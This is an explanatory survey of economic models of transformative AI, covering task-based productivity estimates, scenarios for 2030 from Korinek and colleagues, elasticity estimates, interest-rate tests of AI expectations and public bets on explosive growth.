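*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses a Stanford model that divides the world into 17 regions. Like the scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, the model assumes a path for technology instead of modelling chips or training runs. Firms decide whether to adopt the new technology, which uses more capital and less labour. In the main scenario, labour's share of income in the United States falls ten times as fast over 30 years as it otherwise would.

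In the model, American GDP in 2050 is 71 or 75 percent higher than it would be without the faster technological change (the summary and the main text give different figures). This adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth, far less than in GATE. The pace of technological change is an assumption, so the result is not independent evidence against faster growth.

The simulation does show how a shortage of saving could limit the spread of AI. Firms want to invest more, but people save less because they expect to be richer, so interest rates rise. As in Zeira's model, regions with cheap labour delay adoption, and investors move their money to regions that have adopted. China doesn't adopt the frontier technology until 2046, and world GDP in 2050 is almost unchanged. GATE cannot produce this pattern, because its single planner invests for the whole world.

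## From task-level savings to scenarios for 2030

Estimates of AI's effect over the next few years usually come from a much simpler method than GATE's, one that doesn't model chips or training runs. Researchers work out which tasks AI affects, measure how much it saves on each, and add up the savings. Haskel and Corrado call this task accounting, and note that most studies of AI and productivity use it. The results still vary widely, from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year over the next decade.

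### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the result behind this method in 1978. In a competitive economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the saving times the activity's share of total costs. Suppose that handling invoices accounts for 2 percent of all costs and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then do everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. This gain hardly depends on what the freed clerks and computers do next, because in a competitive economy an extra hour of work is worth about the same in every use.

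The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, only when the savings are large enough to change the activity's share of costs. If σ is 0.5, halving the cost of a small group of tasks shrinks its share of costs by about 29 percent, so further savings there are worth less.

### Two answers from one formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI with four inputs:

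TFP gain ≈ (exposed tasks' share of GDP) · (share of those tasks where AI is worth using) · (saving on labour costs) · (labour's share of the tasks' costs)

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, started from an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper, put their own numbers into the same formula, and got a gain ten times as large. The table uses the values that the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists for the two papers. It starts from Acemoglu's gain of 0.66 percent over ten years and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one after another.

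| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Per year, Acemoglu's gain is about 0.07 percentage points and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68.

The two estimates differ most on exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from ratings of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time a task takes, while Aghion and Bunel's comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study gives a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP, but in the task model the two shares can differ greatly.

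A study of computer vision found that AI was worth its cost in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu's calculation holds this fraction constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises it to about 50 percent. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80 percent.

Acemoglu estimated the saving on labour costs by averaging the results of two experiments. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which AI made programmers 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was very narrowly defined.

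Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, using the lowest and highest plausible values of every input. To check this range without the formula, they compared AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth would rise by 1.3 points a year if AI matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 if it matched digital technology in the United States around 2000. They expect the boost to end once every firm has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up research.

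In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected productivity gains separately for 65 American industries. They estimated gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year, with the largest in knowledge-intensive services.

The experiments behind the labour savings date from 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tried to allow for this by measuring how much faster people finish tasks with newer models. Each year of model progress cut the time by 8 percent. With a projected productivity effect of 175 percent, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

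That figure is higher than its inputs support, because no saving can exceed 100 percent of costs. If workers produce 2.75 times as much per hour, labour costs per unit fall by 64 percent. The gain is about 12 percent when measured in logarithms, which suit the theorem better for changes this large. The calculation also ignores whether AI is worth using in each exposed task.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

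Korinek and colleagues built the same formula into a larger model that also covers capital, wages and unemployment. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published their paper in September 2026 through its Anthropic Institute. The company has an obvious interest in how people see AI's effects on the economy, and some of the inputs come from data on how people use Claude. However, the equations are public, and readers can change the main inputs in its online scenario explorer, *What will our economic future look like?* Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

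The model divides workers into two groups. AI affects the tasks of the 62 percent in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work. It does not affect the work of everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. The model does not include robots, which is largely why it stops in January 2030.

Five inputs describe AI:

- **Reach** is the share of all human tasks, weighted by wages, that AI affects. It was 14 percent in mid-2026, judging by which tasks people used Claude for.
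- **Use** is how often people or firms actually use AI for those tasks. Korinek and colleagues put it at 10 percent in mid-2026. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but most firms use it for only a few tasks.
- **Saving** is how much cheaper AI makes a task, measured as a logarithm. A value of 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36 percent.
- **Automation share** is how much of AI's work it does by itself rather than by helping a person. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat product look like automation, and about three quarters of the use through its programming interface.
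- **New tasks** is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest about one from 1947 to 1987 and about a half from 1987 to 2017.

| Input, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
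| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

These inputs lead to the results below. The first five rows are differences from an economy without AI.

| Result, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
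| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying reach by use gives the share of tasks done with AI, which was 1.4 percent in mid-2026. By 2030, this share is 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore requires the share to grow about 20-fold in three and a half years.

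Net of new tasks, AI automates about 1.8 percent of the remaining human tasks a year in the substantial scenario. This is close to the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950, although they weight tasks differently. In the extreme scenario, the net rate is 8.6 percent a year, twice the rate they found in the computer industry. Even in that scenario, growth in 2030 is about half of the 30 percent that Davidson calls explosive.

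### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent, where 0.6 is the labour share. The exact solution is slightly lower because the cheaper tasks become a smaller part of total costs. Yet GDP rises by 8.3 percent, because the economy also has more capital.

The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital's share of income averages about 42 percent over the period, so the extra capital raises output by about 5.4 percent. Higher unemployment lowers it by about 0.5 percent. With the 3.1 percent from TFP, the total gain in output is roughly 8 percent.

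Some of the extra capital would appear after any rise in productivity, since a richer economy saves and invests more. The rest comes from automation. When AI takes over contract review from lawyers, the economy needs more computers to do that work, and the lawyers can do something else.

### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the substantial scenario and moves one input at a time to its extreme value. It uses the model's equations with full employment and no extra research, so the starting point differs slightly from the published result.

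| Change from the substantial scenario | TFP | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.0% | +8.9% | +1.7% | 56.1% |
| Reach rises from 30% to 50% | +5.0% | +15.5% | +2.7% | 53.4% |
| Use rises from 40% to 60% | +4.5% | +13.8% | +2.5% | 54.0% |
| Saving rises from 0.45 to 0.80 | +4.9% | +11.1% | +5.1% | 56.7% |
| Automation share rises from 75% to 90% | +3.0% | +9.8% | +1.2% | 55.3% |
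| No new tasks | +3.0% | +10.9% | +0.5% | 54.4% |
| All five changes | +13.0% | +43.3% | +6.5% | 44.6% |

Reach matters most for GDP. A larger saving adds almost as much to TFP as wider reach does, but only a third as much to GDP, because it moves no additional work to machines and so requires little extra capital. A larger saving is much better for workers, however. It triples the rise in the average wage and even raises the labour share slightly, because the automated tasks become so cheap that people spend less of their income on them.

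The automation share and the number of new tasks determine who does the work but have no effect on TFP. With no new tasks for people, GDP is 2 points higher because firms build more machines, but most of the wage gain disappears.

Separately, the five changes add about 17 points to GDP. Together they add 34, because the inputs multiply each other.

Reach and use are always multiplied together, so slow adoption can cancel out fast progress in capabilities. AI that could do 80 percent of cognitive work would have the extreme scenario's reach, but if people used it for only 24 percent of that work, the share of tasks done with AI would be 12 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts that AI will become extremely good but will spread through the economy more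 slowly.

### Who supplies the capital

The split of the gains between workers and owners depends on how readily savers provide more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. The table shows the extreme scenario with other values for this response. The last column shows labour income (output times the labour share) relative to the economy without AI.

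| Rise in capital per 1% rise in its earnings | GDP | Average wage | Labour share | Total labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% (baseline) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% | about 0% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% | +17% |

Caselli and Manning proved that better technology raises the average wage when the supply of capital is unlimited. If capital is scarce, wages can fall even though output rises.

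The baseline value is a judgement by Korinek and colleagues. It is half of an estimate for the very long run, but they say it is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

The extreme scenario requires an enormous amount of investment. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and in this scenario the capital stock is 56 percent larger by 2030. That increase would cost nearly two years of GDP, almost all of it spent after mid-2026. Investment would have to rise by about half of GDP every year, on top of the normal quarter. Even the substantial scenario needs an extra 14 percent of GDP a year.

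Less might be enough. The model has only one kind of capital, which wears out at 5 percent a year. Chips wear out much faster and have to earn more per dollar each year, so a smaller stock of them could produce the same output. Foreign savers could also fund part of the investment, but they would receive part of the extra income. Still, the first row of the table may be closer to what the extreme inputs would produce by 2030, and even that outcome would require extra investment of about a third of GDP a year.

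### Lower wages or fewer jobs

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some workers have to move to other occupations. If they moved immediately, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 43 percent higher than without AI, rather than 32 percent higher. Two frictions account for the difference.

One is job search. In the model, people who lose cognitive jobs look for work in both groups of occupations, but in normal times a search outside their own group is only 17 percent as effective as one within it. This figure is based on how often unemployed Americans change groups when they find work. The substantial scenario lowers it to 8 percent and the extreme scenario to 4 percent, because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once. Employers in the growing occupations also take time to advertise new jobs.

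The other friction is that wages adjust slowly. If the cognitive wage fell far enough, firms would keep all their cognitive workers. In the model it closes only half of the gap to that level each year, and firms lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage. Korinek and colleagues say economists do not agree on this speed, which affects the extreme scenario a great deal:

| How fast the cognitive wage adjusts | Wage in cognitive occupations | Unemployment, cognitive workers | GDP |
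|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half of the gap each year (baseline) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

Cognitive workers lose in every row, through lower pay or fewer jobs.

Some reviewers of the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Whether they shrink depends partly on σ. At the model's value of 0.5, when AI helps people do a task more cheaply, about half of the saved labour goes into doing more of it and the rest is no longer needed. If σ were above one, demand would grow by more than enough to absorb the saved labour, and occupations that AI mostly assists would expand. Tasks that AI does by itself would still reduce employment.

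Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticises the model for calculating GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it. With 12 percent unemployment, a fall in spending could cause further layoffs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would work in the opposite direction.

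### Does labour income fall?

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by about a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) calls this striking and says the central argument of his own paper on redistribution is that workers can get a smaller share of income without earning less.

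In this scenario, the average wage rises by 9.7 percent, but that average covers only people with jobs. About 8 percent fewer people have jobs, so total wages barely rise. Workers in cognitive occupations together earn 31 percent less than they would without AI, and workers in other occupations together gain nearly as much as those workers lose.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income of cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They say no government has ever compensated people on this scale for technological change.

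Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic. Over ten years, much of the adjustment can happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. Governments could also shift taxes from wages to consumption. If labour's share of consumption is 45 percent, each dollar shifted leaves workers 55 cents better off. Tabarrok adds that American unemployment benefits rose to about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, during a recession.

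That precedent was temporary and much smaller than 9 percent of GDP, and retirement does little for people who lose their jobs before 2030. The claim that total labour income will not fall is also fragile, because it depends on the supply of capital. In the table above, labour income falls by 17 percent if capital responds weakly and rises by 17 percent if its supply is unlimited.

Workers could fare worse in a smaller boom. Korinek and colleagues model a case that takes its reach, use and saving from the substantial scenario, and its automation share, lack of new tasks and difficult job search from the extreme scenario. They also assume that capital responds weakly. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the extra GDP.

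Tabarrok also ran the model's code for ten years instead of stopping in 2030, and found that workers as a group would need a transfer only in the modest scenario. But Korinek and colleagues stop trusting a model without robots well before ten years.

### Why growth cannot explode in this model

Research adds very little by 2030, because ideas accumulate slowly. If AI raises GDP, and with it research spending, by 5 percent, measured TFP growth from new ideas rises only from about 1.00 to 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent in 2030 instead of 1.67 percent.

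The feedback loop is also too weak to sustain itself. Jones and Tonetti's measure of increasing returns, D, is only about 0.35 in this model, far below the threshold of one. They got 0.95 even when AI continued past patterns, because research in their model also improves machines, which leads to more automation. In this model, ideas make people more productive but do not automate anything.

AI can never affect more than the 62 percent of human work that is cognitive, and the other tasks are weak links that limit total output. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, every displaced worker found another job and capital were unlimited, GDP would be about seven times as high as without AI. It would then return to its ordinary growth rate.

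The model can represent faster AI progress only if the user enters larger values for reach or saving. Anthropic's explorer describes the extreme scenario as probably requiring AI to improve itself recursively. The model calculates the economic consequences of assuming such rapid progress, but it cannot show whether AI's improvements to its own software would be strong enough to produce it. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

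### What Americans expect

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the inputs to the model, rather than asking them to forecast GDP or unemployment. They asked which of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, AI would be able to do as well as a skilled professional. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find jobs in new occupations.

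The median respondent expects that by 2030 AI will be able to do six of the eight tasks, and that people will use it for 40 percent of what it can do. AI would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and about half of its work would be automation. Displaced workers would take about eight months to find a new job, compared with three months in normal times.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model for each of the 3,259 people who gave usable answers to all five questions about 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent. The middle half of results had GDP gains between 3 and 19 percent, and about 10 percent of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent think it never will.

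The results also depend on how the survey asks about capabilities. The median cognitive worker's answers about the list of eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, the same group expects AI to be able to do the work in only 27 percent of their hours. The full sample's median answer to the task list also implies 71 percent. With full employment and the median answers to the other questions, that figure raises GDP by about 11 percent, while the 27 percent figure would raise it by about 4 percent.

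## How the models are tested against data, markets and forecasts

The modest and extreme scenarios use the same equations and start from the same economy in mid-2026. Evidence can favour one scenario if it gives a precise estimate of a parameter such as σ, or if it shows early signs that only one scenario would produce. Interest rates and expert forecasts can reveal what investors and economists expect, but those expectations may be wrong.

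### Estimates of σ

In a 2022 review, Sebastian Gechert and three colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of one. They attributed most of that figure to flaws in the evidence. Low estimates were less likely to be published, comparisons between countries gave higher values than data on industries or firms, and many studies left out information about how firms choose their capital. After correcting for these problems, they estimated σ at 0.3.

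If σ between tasks had the same values, then under the weak-link formula infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by 38 at σ = 0.9 but by only 1.19 at σ = 0.3.

The estimate also depends on what economists compare. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole. These are higher than the values for a single factory, because cheaper machines also shift business towards the factories that use more of them. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) got about 1.25 by comparing countries, the kind of evidence that Gechert and colleagues discount.

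All these studies cover machines that could do only part of a worker's job, so their results may not apply to machines that could do all of it. In the earlier model of robots, firms build none until capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot. Until then, an economist would measure a σ of exactly one, whether a robot cost $1 million or $100 million. Past that point, extra capital can replace workers one for one. Data from before the threshold therefore can't be used to estimate the price of robots, which determines what happens after it.

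Past estimates are more informative about weak links between tasks, because weak links depend partly on what people want to buy and how the steps of production fit together, and better AI does not directly change either.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that cheap computing was about to set off runaway growth. In his model, this happens if computing substitutes well enough for other inputs. Productivity growth should then speed up, capital's share of income should rise towards 100 percent, and information technology should make up a growing share of the economy. Most of the data contradicted these predictions. Some trends, such as the rise in capital's share of income, matched them but were slow, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

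The table applies similar tests to current American data. The computer figures come from Jones and Tonetti, and the rest come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Indicator | On a path to a singularity | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | Keeps rising | 2.3% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947 |
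| Labour share | Falls towards zero | 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947 |
| Computers' share of income | Keeps rising | 3%, down from 4.3% in the late 1990s |
| Growth of real hourly pay | Speeds up, unless machines become perfect substitutes for workers | 0.7% over the past year |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period, but only to its long-run average. The faster growth began in 2019, before firms had today's AI.

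The labour share is the one indicator that clearly fits. But it began to fall long before firms had generative AI, and higher profit margins lower it just as automation does. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent in a year. (The bureau's labour share covers nonfarm business, so its level is not comparable with the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy.)

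Choosing different figures can make the signs of acceleration look much stronger. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. At nonfinancial corporations it rose by 5.0 percent over the year. But in nonfarm business as a whole it rose by 2.4 percent over the year, and in manufacturing it fell slightly.

### Why early data fit both slow and fast growth

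Suppose one economy grows at a steady 2 percent a year, while another starts at 2 percent but has a growth rate proportional to its output. The second economy's output becomes infinite after 50 years. But after five years it is growing at 2.2 percent, and its output is only 0.5 percent higher than the first economy's. After ten years it is growing at 2.5 percent and is 2 percent ahead. Jones and Tonetti's simulated paths are also nearly identical for decades. Similarly, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is consistent with feedback loops above or below the threshold.

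Errors in measuring productivity are large compared with the effect AI could have had so far. Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks done with AI at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. If AI already saved as much on each task as the modest or substantial scenario assumes for 2030, then by Hulten's theorem it would have raised total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far. A single revision by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which changed productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, raised the measured level of output per hour by about 0.3 percent.

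Even a clear acceleration in growth might not last. Information technology added roughly 0.65 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth in the late 1990s, but the boost later faded.

Job market data are just as hard to interpret. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the two previous months. Yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation rather than AI. In the modest scenario, unemployment in 2030 is only 0.1 percentage points higher than it would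 be without AI, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Data on particular groups of workers should show an effect sooner. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, which suggests another cause. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he sees little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service has barely changed.

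Investment may be a better early indicator than productivity. Before 2030, the extreme scenario requires extra investment of about half of GDP each year, and the substantial scenario requires about 14 percent of GDP. Spending on that scale would be obvious, though it would reflect what investors expect rather than what AI can do.

### What interest rates imply

If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders have to offer savers a higher return. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, use this to test what financial markets believe. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information.)

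Their reasoning follows from the earlier saving formula. With r as the interest rate after inflation, p as impatience, g as expected growth in consumption and η as the speed at which extra consumption loses its value, adding an annual chance of extinction x gives

r = p + η·g + x

If p is 1 percent and η is 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. An extinction risk of 2 percent a year would add 2 percentage points to either rate.

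Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their paper. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the following 30 to 50 years, the length of the loans they considered, or markets were badly underestimating it.

The test is much weaker if investors are unsure whether explosive growth or extinction is coming. A bond pays a fixed amount at maturity. If growth explodes before then, the bond's owner will already be so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them, and if everyone has died, it is worth nothing. A probability q that one of these happens therefore lowers the bond's price by at most the fraction q, however fast growth becomes. For a bond that matures in T years, this raises the annual yield by at most −ln(1 − q)/T.

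| Chance of explosion or extinction before the bond matures | Maximum rise in 10-year yield | Maximum rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low long-term interest rates are good evidence that investors are not close to certain of explosive growth. But government borrowing, an ageing population and central banks can easily move rates by half a percentage point, so low rates are weak evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance of it.

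Changes in yields give a sharper test than their level. Long-term US yields fell on average around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024, whereas they should rise when investors come to see explosive growth or extinction as more likely. This suggests the releases did not shift investors' expectations toward either outcome, although investors may have changed their minds since.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason to expect even higher rates. In this model, the wealth a household owns when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, so households compete to be wealthy beforehand. One-year interest rates then rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. If people behaved this way, ordinary rates would be strong evidence that they do not expect AI to replace labour soon.

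Other mechanisms push interest rates down. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean new and better goods as well as more of the same. If a dollar will buy a cure for ageing in 2040, people may want to save more for 2040 even though they expect to be rich. The formula also treats the whole economy as one investor, but workers who expect AI to cut their wages would save more, which would lower rates.

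Traders also have little reason to correct the market if it is wrong. Someone who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but may have to wait many years for the bet to pay off. The winnings would then be of little use, because either everyone would be rich or nobody would be alive to spend them.

### The case for and against double-digit growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's review sets out three ways for AI to raise growth about tenfold. AI workers could restore increasing returns, because more output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas. The number of AI workers could also grow very fast. Or automation could raise output so much in a short time that growth would be explosive while it lasted. For example, a tenfold rise in output within nine years requires growth averaging 29 percent a year.

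They weigh nine counterarguments and consider most unlikely to be decisive. The main questions they leave open are how strongly governments would regulate AI, whether physical production would become a bottleneck, how valuable superhuman abilities would be, and how quickly firms could automate. They think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

Historical growth rates offer evidence both for and against growth reaching 30 percent a year. Annual growth in world output has risen about tenfold since 1400, to about 3 percent, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. But the earlier rise added less than 3 percentage points, and the next would have to add 27. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on rough estimates for the distant past, which have little effect on the percentage-point increase.

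Moll and Imas's essay of September 2026 argues against double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, and they agree that a standard growth model can produce an explosion with innocuous-looking parameters. They object to five assumptions that they think must *all* hold in practice:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
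3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

The five assumptions are not independent, since AI good enough to automate most jobs would probably also automate a lot of research. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent.

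The fifth assumption is also stronger than the models require. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, output grew by 15 percent a year with fixed technology. A decade of growth above 10 percent does not depend on explosive progress in technology, although such progress would make double-digit growth much easier, and growth could not keep accelerating for long without it.

The third assumption concerns a possible collapse in demand. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that mass production must decline under full automation because workers are also the customers. The standard reply is that all output is somebody's income. If machines produce the output, the income goes to their owners, who can spend it on consumption or on more machines. Production would decline as Ford describes only if owners did neither and central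 banks failed to make up for the lost spending. That could happen during a sudden wave of layoffs, but it is harder to see why it would last 15 years.

The first two assumptions, about the pace of automation and the strength of weak links, matter more. Jones and Tonetti estimate that growth of 10 percent a year would require firms to automate tasks about four times as fast as they have since 1950. Peter McCluskey disagrees with Moll and Imas mainly about the pace of automation, and expects AI to take over the supposed weak links soon.

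Moll and Imas suggest that people inside the AI industry may project what they see around them onto the rest of the economy. They also note that GDP may miss part of AI's benefits. People's lives could therefore improve explosively without explosive growth in measured output. For example, if AI gave everyone an excellent doctor almost for free, people would be far better off, but GDP might hardly change.

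### Betting on growth

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Because the baseline is the previous peak, a rebound from a recession would not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics come to include AI systems in the population.

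At odds of four to one, someone who bets on fast growth breaks even if the chance of winning is 20 percent. But a bettor who wins because of explosive growth will need the money less. If growth had made the winner 50 percent richer and η were 1, the bet would be worth taking only if the chance of winning were above 27 percent.

The threshold is high enough that MacAskill's side could narrowly lose even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year before 2030. If the population grew by half a percent, output per person would rise by about 14.8 percent. Moll would also win if growth reached 12 percent in 2033 or 40 percent in 2036, so the bet cannot settle whether explosive growth is possible. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and would side with Moll.

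Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet with the same odds but a higher threshold and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett wins $4,000 worth of shares in a stock index fund if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043, and otherwise pays Ted Sanders $1,000 worth. The shares would probably rise in value if growth exploded, which partly solves the problem of winning money when it matters least.

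### What economists and AI experts expect

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, output after ten years would be 1.2 times today's at the low end and 16 times at the high end.

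The economist Tom Cunningham compiled forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth from 2025 to 2035. Economists and official institutions almost all expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while people in the AI industry expect much more, in some cases 30. Cunningham argues that both groups largely accept the same economics and disagree about whether AI will become capable enough to raise growth that much.

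Karger and colleagues tested that explanation with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their main sample had 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. They also surveyed 401 members of the public. Each person forecast growth twice, first without assuming any particular AI scenario and then assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and robots can help in any home or factory.

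| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

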